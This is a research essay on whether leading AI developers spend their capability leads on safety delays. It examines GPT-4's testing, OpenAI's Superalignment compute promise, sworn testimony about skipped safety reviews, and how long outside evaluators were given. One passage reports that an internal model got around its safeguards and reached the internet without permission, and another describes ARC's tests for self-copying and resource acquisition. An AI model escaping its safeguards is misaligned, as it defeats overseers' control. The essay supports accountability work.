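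Even the start date of a lead is uncertain. Epoch records that OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. A lead counted from the announcement is nearly four months longer than one counted from the release.

The leader mostly can't see its rivals' unreleased models either, so it has to estimate when they were ready from their release dates, without knowing how long the wait before release was. Some news gets out through insider leaks and a culture of boasting, according to researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. But boasts are a poor guide, because a company that wants to attract staff or investors has reason to exaggerate.

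A leading developer may also know less about its own model than one would expect. Stix and colleagues say it is unclear whether companies test internal models as thoroughly as released ones. The developer may also be six months ahead in one skill and level with its rivals in another, so it has no single lead to use.

### The share of a lead spent on caution

The same delay is a bigger sacrifice for a company with a smaller lead, so to compare companies one can divide the delay by the lead:

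share spent on caution = delay attributable to safety ÷ lead when the model was ready

The delay due to safety is the time between when the company would have released the model without the extra safety work and when it actually released it. This excludes routine testing and any time when something else would have held up the release anyway.

Suppose Developer A finishes a model on 1 March and its rival, Developer B, will have an equal one on 1 September, giving A a six-month lead. Routine testing takes a month, so A could release on 1 April, but it announces that it needs more time for safeguards and releases on 1 August.

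Safety work may not account for all of this four-month delay, which took up two thirds of the lead. Suppose A was also short of computing power and couldn't have served its customers before 1 June. Without the extra safety work, A would have released on that date. The safety work therefore delayed release by only two months, from June to August, and A used a third of its lead for caution.

A gave up nothing by working on safeguards during April and May, because it had no way of selling the model. A might object, perhaps rightly, that it would have waited until August even with plenty of computing power, but that would only be a reason to think well of its intentions.

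The next training run needs a separate calculation. If A's staff used the new model from 1 March to build its successor, and the successor arrived on time, then A used a third of its lead to delay the release and none of it to slow development. Two months of training at half speed counts as a one-month delay.

A share above 100% means that the company kept waiting after its rival had caught up. This would be impressive if the company knew about the rival, but it might have overestimated its lead. It therefore also helps to know how long the company believed its lead was. If A had expected B to finish on 1 May, waiting until August would show much more caution than the figure of a third suggests.

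With real companies, both the length of the lead and the delay attributable to safety are uncertain, and the errors multiply when one is divided by the other. If outsiders could establish only that A's lead was between four and eight months and that the delay attributable to safety was between one and four months, the share of the lead spent on safety could be anything from an eighth to all of it.

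The measure has gaps even when the numbers are good. A company that prepares its safeguards during training, and so has no need to wait, gets no credit for doing so, and a month of careless testing counts the same as a month of excellent work. A high share suggests that a company was willing to give up time for caution, but it doesn't show what that time achieved.

### Evidence about a delay

To calculate the share and judge what the company did with the time, one would want to know:

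- when training ended, when staff began to use the model, when customers got it, and what release date the company had planned before the delay;
- how long insiders and outsiders tested the model, and whether the company released the same version that they tested;
- what share of staff and computing power went to safety, both before the delay and during it;
- what the model did inside the company in the meantime, especially whether it worked on its successor.

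The planned date is particularly useful if the company recorded it at the time. Outsiders can't check a date disclosed only afterwards, even if it is honest. For instance, Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had originally planned to release Mythos in February, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026).

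Which step a company delayed also matters. When Anthropic announced its delay in November, CoinGape reported that the company had put off the release of its next model until January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that it had put off pretraining. Of the two, only a delay to pretraining would reduce the company's internal lead.

The share of a company's staff and computing power devoted to safety helps distinguish extra safety work from ordinary work that took longer than expected. If safety received 6% of computing power both before and during a delay, the company may have spent most of that time finishing the product. A jump to 20% would be hard to explain that way. Some safety work needs little computing power, so the staff figures are needed as well.

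### Other reasons for a delay

Computing power is often scarce. In the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A company may therefore have to limit a large, expensive model to a few partners for a while, and it will probably prefer to give safety as the reason. If access widens when new data centres open rather than when new safeguards are ready, a shortage of computing power is the more likely explanation.

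Products also take time to finish. During Mythos's restricted release, Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* described Anthropic as racing to get the model "market ready" while presenting itself as a responsible member of society. Both can be true, since the same engineers may work on reliability and on safeguards. But work that customers would have demanded anyway isn't a sacrifice for safety.

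A delay can be good publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable. People have suspected this motive since 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, is still unsure whether that was a marketing gimmick, but leans towards thinking the worry was genuine. Publicity is a weaker explanation for unannounced delays and for long ones, since most of the attention comes at the start while the company keeps losing sales.

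Governments sometimes make the decision to hold a model back. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of company safety practices. Time lost to such an order doesn't count as the company's own caution. A company that waits because it expects an order is harder to judge. If it would have released the model under a less strict government, the credit should go mainly to the government.

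A company may also stop because something has gone wrong. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, whereas Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. A lead is a less convincing explanation for a delay that follows an incident, because a company without a lead might have stopped too.

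When several of these causes are present at once, it is better to give a range for the share than to pick whichever cause the company or its critics prefer.

### Comparing a developer with itself

It is fairer to compare a developer with itself, when ahead and when behind, than with its rivals. Suppose Developer C holds every model for three months, whether it is ahead or not, while Developer D holds its models for one month when it is ahead and releases them at once when it is behind. In a year when C leads, C waits three months and D doesn't wait at all, so a lead seems to add three months of caution. But C would have waited three months anyway. Comparing each developer with itself shows that a lead adds no caution at C and one month at D.

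This comparison has its own weakness, because other things change as a company moves from behind to ahead. If Naam is right, Anthropic overtook OpenAI with Mythos Preview. But that model was also much better than earlier ones at finding software vulnerabilities, so any lead Anthropic gained came with a new reason to wait. A partial remedy is to check how long the next company holds back a similarly dangerous model. If it waits as long without a lead, the danger probably explains the delay.

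There are also very few cases. The top place may have changed hands 17 times, but most leads were too short for a company to have done much with them. The best-known long waits before release by companies that were plausibly ahead are Anthropic's with an early Claude in 2022, OpenAI's with GPT-4, and Anthropic's with Mythos. Amodei says the 2022 wait "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI", according to NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*.

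Three cases are weak evidence. If companies were as likely to wait as not, whatever their lead, all three would still wait one time in eight. These cases are also well known because the companies waited. A company that used its lead to release early had no reason to announce it, so a fair count would include every model that put its developer ahead. For most of those models, nobody outside the company knows when the model was ready.

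### What companies publish

Release dates are public, and developers sometimes disclose other dates, such as when Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally. They also describe many of their tests in system cards. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* finds no standard way for companies to report on the models they use internally.

Two sets of rules help a little. California's law SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for them to describe how they have used a model, including in developing other models. Neither specifies what the companies must make public, and most recent leads have lasted less than a quarter. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adds that some rules exempt "research" but not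 "deployment", and that the line between the two is unclear. A company could therefore use a model for important work and still regard it as research.

The paper on disclosure proposes that developers report, among other things, how much of their computing power for running models goes to internal ones, how long those models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These figures would help considerably to show whether a company that had delayed a release was still using the model to get ahead.

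The paper also recognises a danger in publishing them. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal use, its rivals might speed up their own research. The paper suggests publishing rough summaries and giving the sensitive numbers to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality. Those regulators or outsiders could then check how a company was using its lead, but the public could not.

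### Safety scorecards

With so little data on time, people often compare companies using scorecards. The best known is the AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. For the July 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous abilities, safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral, a French company, came last with 0.33.

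The scorecard shows whether a company has a given practice and when it weakens a promise, but it can't show whether a lead made the company more careful. The three top-scoring companies are also among the leaders in capability, but they are large and long established, and they disclose more than most of the others.

Changes in scores over time don't help much either. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, Anthropic scored 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. Their scores had hardly moved by the following July, although the top place in capability had changed several times and Anthropic had begun to withhold Mythos. This doesn't show that leads have no effect on caution, because the index has no indicator for how long a company waits, and even a very long delay might not have changed a grade. Small changes also mean little, because the institute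 added two indicators and a panel member between the editions, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator.

The grades depend mostly on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims or easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey. One was xAI, which had answered for every earlier edition. Its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65.

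Some of the survey's questions show much more directly than the grades how a company uses a lead. The institute asked for the longest time that any outside tester had continuous access to a model before release, and the published table contains only two answers, both "more than two weeks". It also asked how many technical staff work mainly on safety. Z.ai answered "10+", while the others that answered described their teams without giving a number. Asked whether outsiders finished testing before or after staff began to use the model widely, one company answered "before" and another "after". The institute separately advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before it begins, "rather than after".

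But the survey's questions about outside testing cover only each company's most capable *publicly deployed* model. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, that the public couldn't use. Its answers cited the system card for Opus 4.7 and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, so they don't cover the model that may have put the company ahead.

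## What developers did with their leads from 2022 to early 2024

By the autumn of 2022, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had an unreleased language model that could hold a convincing conversation. OpenAI was the first to release a product, ChatGPT, in November, while Google and Anthropic have a reputation for holding their models back that year. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which led the field for about a year. No developer has had as long a lead since, so OpenAI's conduct in that period is some of the best evidence on how a leader behaves.

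| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Anthropic finishes training the first Claude |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and starts recruiting outside testers |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft previews a new Bing that runs on GPT-4 |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude |
| July 2023 | OpenAI promises computing power to its Superalignment team |
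| Early 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3 overtakes GPT-4 |
| May 2024 | OpenAI disbands the Superalignment team |

### Google and LaMDA

Google had a chatbot called LaMDA well before ChatGPT appeared. At a company meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity by not releasing it. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, and Jeff Dean, its head of AI, defended the decision. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that they worried the system would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Dean said Google faced more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively. Gizmodo reported that the executives also feared a chatbot's mistakes would damage trust in Google's other products.

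Google didn't plan to wait long. Entrepreneur quotes the company as saying it was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products". By early March 2023 it had announced a chatbot called Bard, and staff were already questioning Pichai about it (Mollman, *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, 2023). The risk to Google's reputation is unlikely to have fallen much in three months, but with a rival now on the market, Google had more to lose by waiting.

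Google also had a commercial reason to leave chatbots alone. It earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to look at them. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* quotes a Morgan Stanley analyst who described a persistent fear that language models would take market share from Google and disrupt its position as the way people enter the internet. A company with that worry has reason to hold back its own chatbot until somebody else releases one and then to hurry, which is roughly what Google did. The public may still have benefited from the wait, but Google was protecting its brand and probably its search business, and it never claimed to be using a lead to study the dangers of advanced AI.

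### Anthropic and the first Claude

Anthropic had about 50 employees when it finished training Claude, some three months before ChatGPT came out. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he kept the model for further internal testing. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told Perrigo in 2024, "but it's not totally clear-cut." Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he gave the same reason on a podcast in February 2026 and called the decision "very commercially expensive".

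Both accounts are Amodei's own and date from well after the event, and his reason may not explain the whole wait. A race had plainly begun once ChatGPT took off, but Anthropic didn't release Claude until March 2023, more than three months later. If fear of starting a race had been the only obstacle, the company could have released Claude in December. Perhaps it wanted to finish its tests, or perhaps 50 people couldn't turn a model into a product any faster. If the team's size was the reason, Anthropic would have had to wait for part of that time anyway.

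It is also unclear whether Anthropic had a lead. Claude was about three months ahead of ChatGPT, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a stronger model than the first Claude, that same summer. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first on the market even though it was the smallest and least well-funded frontier company. If Amodei's account is right, his beliefs about AI explain the delay better than Anthropic's position in the race does. That would count against the view that a lead is what makes a developer careful, because Anthropic was careful without much of a lead.

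### Seven months of work on GPT-4

OpenAI has given two different lengths for its safety work on GPT-4. It wrote in its announcement that it had spent six months aligning the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), first dated the day after the release, gave eight months. In a later edition of the system card, OpenAI changed eight to six and added a footnote explaining that some of the work had begun earlier, such as safety tests on versions of the model from before training ended.

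OpenAI's other dates suggest a wait of between six and eight months. According to its *GPT-4 System Card*, training finished in August 2022, and the company had been working on the model and its release plans since early that month. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the launch on 14 March 2023, just over seven months later. The eight-month figure probably includes the tests during training, and the six-month figure probably leaves out the first few weeks after training.

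Much of that time went on work that any product would have needed. When OpenAI referred to the end of training, it almost certainly meant the end of pretraining. A pretrained model only continues a text, and OpenAI noted that the pretrained GPT-4 needed careful prompting even to respond to a question with an answer. Post-training made it useful and also made it safer. By OpenAI's own measurements, the finished model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with forbidden requests and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Customers would have demanded more factual answers anyway, though safety researchers care more about the drop in compliance with forbidden requests. OpenAI was also short of computing power. It expected to be "severely capacity constrained" at launch, so it limited how much paying subscribers could use GPT-4 and put outside programmers on a waiting list.

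Some of the work went beyond what customers would have asked for. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts look for dangers in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and it used their findings. For example, it collected extra training data to make the model better at refusing requests for help making dangerous chemicals.

If OpenAI held GPT-4 four months longer than Anthropic held Claude 3, as in the earlier invented example, its internal lead was about 16 months. If it used four of the seven months it held GPT-4 for safety work that it would otherwise have skipped, it gave up about a quarter of that lead for caution. Even if it used all seven months this way, the share was less than half.

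OpenAI couldn't have known any of this in 2022. Google had LaMDA and far more money, and for all OpenAI knew, it could have released something as good as GPT-4 within months. If OpenAI believed its lead was three months and still waited seven, it deserves a good deal of credit, but there is no public record of how long it thought its lead was.

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that it spent months on safety partly because of the danger of a race in which safety standards fall and everyone speeds up. It asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect that danger. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce it, as would quieter publicity. OpenAI explained that quieter publicity has limited effect, but gave no reason for not delaying. A six-month delay would have moved the release to September 2023, which turned out to be about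 half a year before Claude 3 came out.

The testing also had gaps. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The early versions it examined could not. But OpenAI never gave ARC the final version, which had improvements that might have helped with such tasks, including the ability to take in longer texts. OpenAI did its own adversarial testing of the launch version on 10 March, four days before release. ARC's earlier results were reassuring, and the model was probably too weak to do what ARC was looking for, but OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the released version before anyone could reliably judge this risk, and it launched without that test.

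### ChatGPT and Bing

While it was still testing GPT-4, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on the older and weaker GPT-3.5. Perrigo describes the result as a "frenzy of hype and investment" that reshaped the technology industry. If OpenAI was keeping GPT-4 back partly to avoid a race, releasing ChatGPT undid much of the benefit. OpenAI may not have expected this. It wrote in the GPT-4 system card that it had learned from recent releases, presumably including ChatGPT, that limiting publicity does little when the public can easily try new abilities.

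OpenAI could argue in its defence that it learns from releasing models. It used data from ChatGPT to make GPT-4 less likely to state falsehoods, and cited lessons from ChatGPT among the reasons for GPT-4's better behaviour. Releasing a weak model early therefore helped make a stronger one safer, but it also gave Google and many investors a reason to hurry, which left less time for safety work on the models after GPT-4.

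Customers also got GPT-4 itself before OpenAI announced it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, opened a limited preview of a new version of its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023, and confirmed on 14 March that it had been running on GPT-4. Members of the public had been using a version of the model for about a month when OpenAI's staff tested the launch version on 10 March. If Bing counts as the release, the wait was about six months instead of seven. OpenAI's restraint in delaying its own product did less good because Microsoft was free to go ahead.

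### Testimony about safety reviews

More evidence about OpenAI's release decisions came out in court. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now competes with it, sued the company and accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Several former insiders testified in the spring of 2026, and some of their testimony concerned the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed new models before release.

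Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip this review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Tasha McCauley was on the board of directors that dismissed Altman for a few days in November 2023. According to Courthouse News, she gave evidence that Altman had told the directors the safety board had reviewed three variants of ChatGPT, when it had reviewed only one.

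The directors also had concerns about a deployment of GPT-4 in India, where Microsoft had reportedly tried an early version of the model in Bing before the safety board had reviewed it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment among the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal.

Murati and McCauley had both come to distrust Altman, and Musk had a commercial interest in weakening OpenAI. The jury rejected Musk's claims, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether models skipped a safety review. Murati and McCauley described separate incidents under penalty of perjury, and both accounts suggest that models did.

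If the accounts of skipped reviews are right, they are stronger evidence than OpenAI's choice of release date against the idea that a lead makes developers more cautious. A company can have many legitimate reasons to launch in March instead of September, but it is harder to explain why a company with no close rival on the market would skip an internal review to save time. However, some of the incidents may have happened when OpenAI was not ahead, and nobody has shown that a skipped review caused harm.

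### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months into GPT-4's year as the leading model, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Bostrom and others hope a leader will make this kind of sacrifice for caution, since chips running safety experiments can't train the next product at the same time.

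Less than a year later, half a dozen people who knew the team's work said that OpenAI had never kept the promise. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team got far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious plans.

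The promise was vague enough that OpenAI could dispute having broken it. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI had spread the total evenly, the team should have received about 4% of the July 2023 computing power in the ten months before it closed. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's total was presumably growing, so the same percentage of a later total would be more computing power. OpenAI might also have meant to deliver most of the computing power at the end, but it disbanded the team in the first year and didn't answer Kahn's questions.

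Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people, within the company. At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months. Fortune (2024) reported that several more researchers and John Schulman, a co-founder, had also left by August.

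Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". They said OpenAI would rely more on testing the models it was developing and less on theories about controlling future ones. This approach is defensible, and Amodei similarly argues that safety research was less useful on the weak models of 2023. But that reasoning doesn't explain why OpenAI promised the computing power, or why it turned down the team's requests while the promise still stood.

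Five of Kahn's sources said the safety team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence. Office politics could explain that, or OpenAI may have felt its rivals catching up. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, OpenAI was refusing the team computing power in the summer and autumn of 2023, when no rival had matched GPT-4.

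OpenAI's year in the lead therefore fits the sceptics' predictions better than Bostrom's hopes. Being ahead may have made it easier to promise safety research a large share of its resources, but the researchers still didn't get their chips. OpenAI released no successor to GPT-4 that year, which seems to point the other way, because a company using its lead purely for speed might have been expected to release one. Outsiders can't tell whether it was holding back a stronger model or hadn't finished one. Leike didn't mention a deliberate delay in his complaints, and neither did Altman and Brockman in their reply.

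### Whether caution lost the market

Many people in the industry could have concluded from ChatGPT's success that waiting is a mistake. Within weeks, Google's employees were asking about a missed opportunity. Perrigo thinks Amodei's decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, a collective action problem, and told Perrigo that he wanted to change the industry so that nobody faced one. His example supports the view that caution depends on agreements or rules, since a company that waits alone can't stop a rival from starting the race.

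But the loss was mostly in the consumer chatbot market, which OpenAI won and where it has been hard to dislodge. Anthropic stayed at the frontier, and by early 2024 it was selling the most capable publicly available model by some measures. By December 2025 investors valued it at $183 billion, and its reputation for safety was helping it win large business customers, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (2025). Google recovered too, and its Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Epoch AI's index in November 2025.

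The estimate of billions also assumes that Claude would have done as well as ChatGPT if it had come out first. A 50-person company might not have coped with that many users, and Anthropic might have had to sell a large share of itself to pay for the chips. But looking only at companies that survived waiting can make people underestimate its risks. Anthropic raised more than $7 billion in its first few years. A cautious start-up without such backers might have missed its chance and closed, and few people would now cite it as an example.

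Google's rapid change of course suggests it learned to move faster. Anthropic seems to have drawn a different conclusion, since Amodei still defends the delay and the company held back another model in 2026. By then it had a large income from business customers, so it could better afford to wait than in 2022.

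## Whether testing time shrank as rivals closed in

OpenAI spent about seven months preparing GPT-4 for release, when no rival was selling anything as good. By 2025, testers reportedly got days. Rivals had caught up by then, so OpenAI may have cut testing because it had lost its lead. But the reports of shorter tests don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI also regained first place more than once, so one can check whether it gave testers more time when it did.

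### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a few months after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had overtaken GPT-4. Neither company had a secure public lead at the time.

According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the May launch date, and testers squeezed their checks for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet it. Three people described the pressure, one of whom complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, and said, "We basically failed at the process." The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which it had announced the previous autumn.

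A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took one week, but said that was long enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed for a few weeks and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI could respond to a bad result this way without delaying the launch, but only if the earlier version didn't have the same fault.

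The week covered only the tests under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outsiders also red-teamed the model, meaning they deliberately tried to make it misbehave. They tested successive versions from early March, two months before the launch, to late June, six weeks after it. Much of their work concerned speech, and OpenAI held back some multimedia features at launch to continue safety work on them. It published the system card in August, 12 weeks after customers got the model.

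GPT-4o was probably not very dangerous. OpenAI rated it low in three of the framework's four risk categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion, and its rules allowed the release of models rated medium or lower. Testers had expected it to pass. Even so, the member of the preparedness team described the reaction afterwards: "We said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

### The Financial Times report and missing documents

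Eleven months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter, who described less thorough tests and fewer resources for reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," and contrasts the few days with the six months allowed for testing GPT-4.

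Comparing GPT-4's months with the days in 2025 makes the drop look bigger than it was. GPT-4's months included product work, whereas the 2025 figure covers only the time testers had with a model. By that measure GPT-4's testing was hurried too, since OpenAI ran its adversarial tests on the launch version only four days before release. Still, eight people said testing had become less thorough as well as shorter, and their accounts are harder to dismiss than one unhappy employee's.

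It is unclear whether OpenAI was still ahead in spring 2025. Its o1 model had ranked first on Epoch AI's index from December 2024 until about March 2025. OpenAI had also announced o3 in December, four months before releasing it, so it may have had an internal lead over the winter. If testers got only days with o3 at the end of those four months, OpenAI used little of any such lead to test the finished model. But it may not have finished the model until spring.

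METR had more than a few days to test o3 and its smaller companion, o4-mini. It still described the time as relatively short, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and expected that more effort would have gotten better performance from the models. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither model reached the framework's High threshold in any of the three risk categories it tracked.

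Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI also launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 in April before publishing safety documentation for either. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, when it was at or near the front, and published the model card, a shorter equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later.

A late model card doesn't prove that a company skipped tests. Google reported giving at least one outside group between three and five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). That was longer than OpenAI gave anyone with GPT-5. But when the card is late, customers start using the model before outsiders can check what the company tested.

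### The code red of December 2025

Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place from GPT-5 on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff and told them to focus on improving ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that OpenAI would delay work on advertising and AI agents. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

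The Verge then reported that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 up from later in December to the 9th, according to Sun (2025). The model came out on the 11th. *When Speed Beats Perfection* (Garner, 2025) adds that OpenAI reportedly overruled some employees who wanted more time, but this account is second-hand and names nobody.

OpenAI denied that the code red had set the date. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, said the model had been "in the works for a while", and other executives said selected customers had been trying it for several weeks. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) points out that this would mean the model was finished before Altman's memo. The two accounts could both be true, since OpenAI may have had a nearly finished model and released it early because of Gemini. In that case it brought the launch forward by less than three weeks, because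 the original date was also in December.

These customers, which included Shopify and Zoom, could tell OpenAI whether GPT-5.2 worked well in their products. That is different from testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Nobody has reported how long the safety testers had, so the episode is better evidence that OpenAI hurried a release than that it cut safety testing.

Although OpenAI was publicly behind Google, Altman had told staff that its next reasoning model beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. Once outsiders could test GPT-5.2, it tied with Gemini 3 Pro on one independent index of coding ability. If Altman was right, OpenAI had an internal lead but still did not feel able to wait while customers could see that Google had the better product.

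### What outside evaluators got

Some outside evaluators publish dates, which makes them a useful check on testing time. In 2024, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found only one recent case of a company sharing a model with an outside evaluator before release. Access later became more common, but it rarely began more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

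The table below combines the Future of Life Institute's figure for GPT-5 with a list from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Miclchen compiled the list with an AI model's help and spot-checked it. The evaluators are METR, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and SecureBio, a biosecurity group. The last column gives each developer's public position, judging by Epoch AI's scores.

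| Model | Outside access before release | Developer's public position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR: 7 days, on an earlier version | Ahead |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR: about a week | Behind |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR: 15 days to 3 weeks | Unclear |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Longest for any evaluator: 2 to 3 weeks | Ahead on release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI: a week at most | Behind |
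| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR: 2 weeks | Just overtaken |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI: 8 days | Behind |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI: 3 working days | Level or ahead |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio: 8 days | Ahead |

Developers that were ahead did not give evaluators noticeably more time. The fairest comparison is between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, because the developer and the evaluator are the same. UK AISI had eight days to test Opus 4.5, when Anthropic was behind Google. Less than three months later, when Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI or passed it, UK AISI had three working days to test Opus 4.6. This is the opposite of what one would expect if moving ahead allowed more time for testing, but two models are too few to establish a pattern, and many companies never disclose how long evaluators had.

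A long testing window doesn't prove that a developer is careful. xAI reported the longest window in the Future of Life Institute's survey, more than five weeks for Grok 4, but did not name the evaluators. It also got some of the lowest grades in the institute's AI Safety Index.

An evaluator's usable time may be much shorter than the full testing period. METR kept a log of its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early version on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was final. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. Most of the published results therefore came from the last part of the two weeks.

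Apollo Research received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken a long time. Peter Wildeford, a researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, praised Anthropic for disclosing this but complained that outside testers got no time for meaningful tests.

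In September 2026, UK AISI got no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Only selected American organisations could use the model at the time, so Anthropic may have withheld it for reasons other than haste.

### The case for shorter tests

In response to the Financial Times, OpenAI pointed to automated tools and to tests on "near final" models. Companies and some evaluators also argue that much of the earlier testing still applies to a new model because it often differs little from the last one.

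METR partly agreed in the case of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it called a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was about 2 hours 40 minutes. Two weeks may well be enough to test an improvement that small. But METR's conclusion also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified, and small improvements add up. By June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was around 11 hours on METR's standard method and a revised set of tasks, though METR did not consider the figure reliable.

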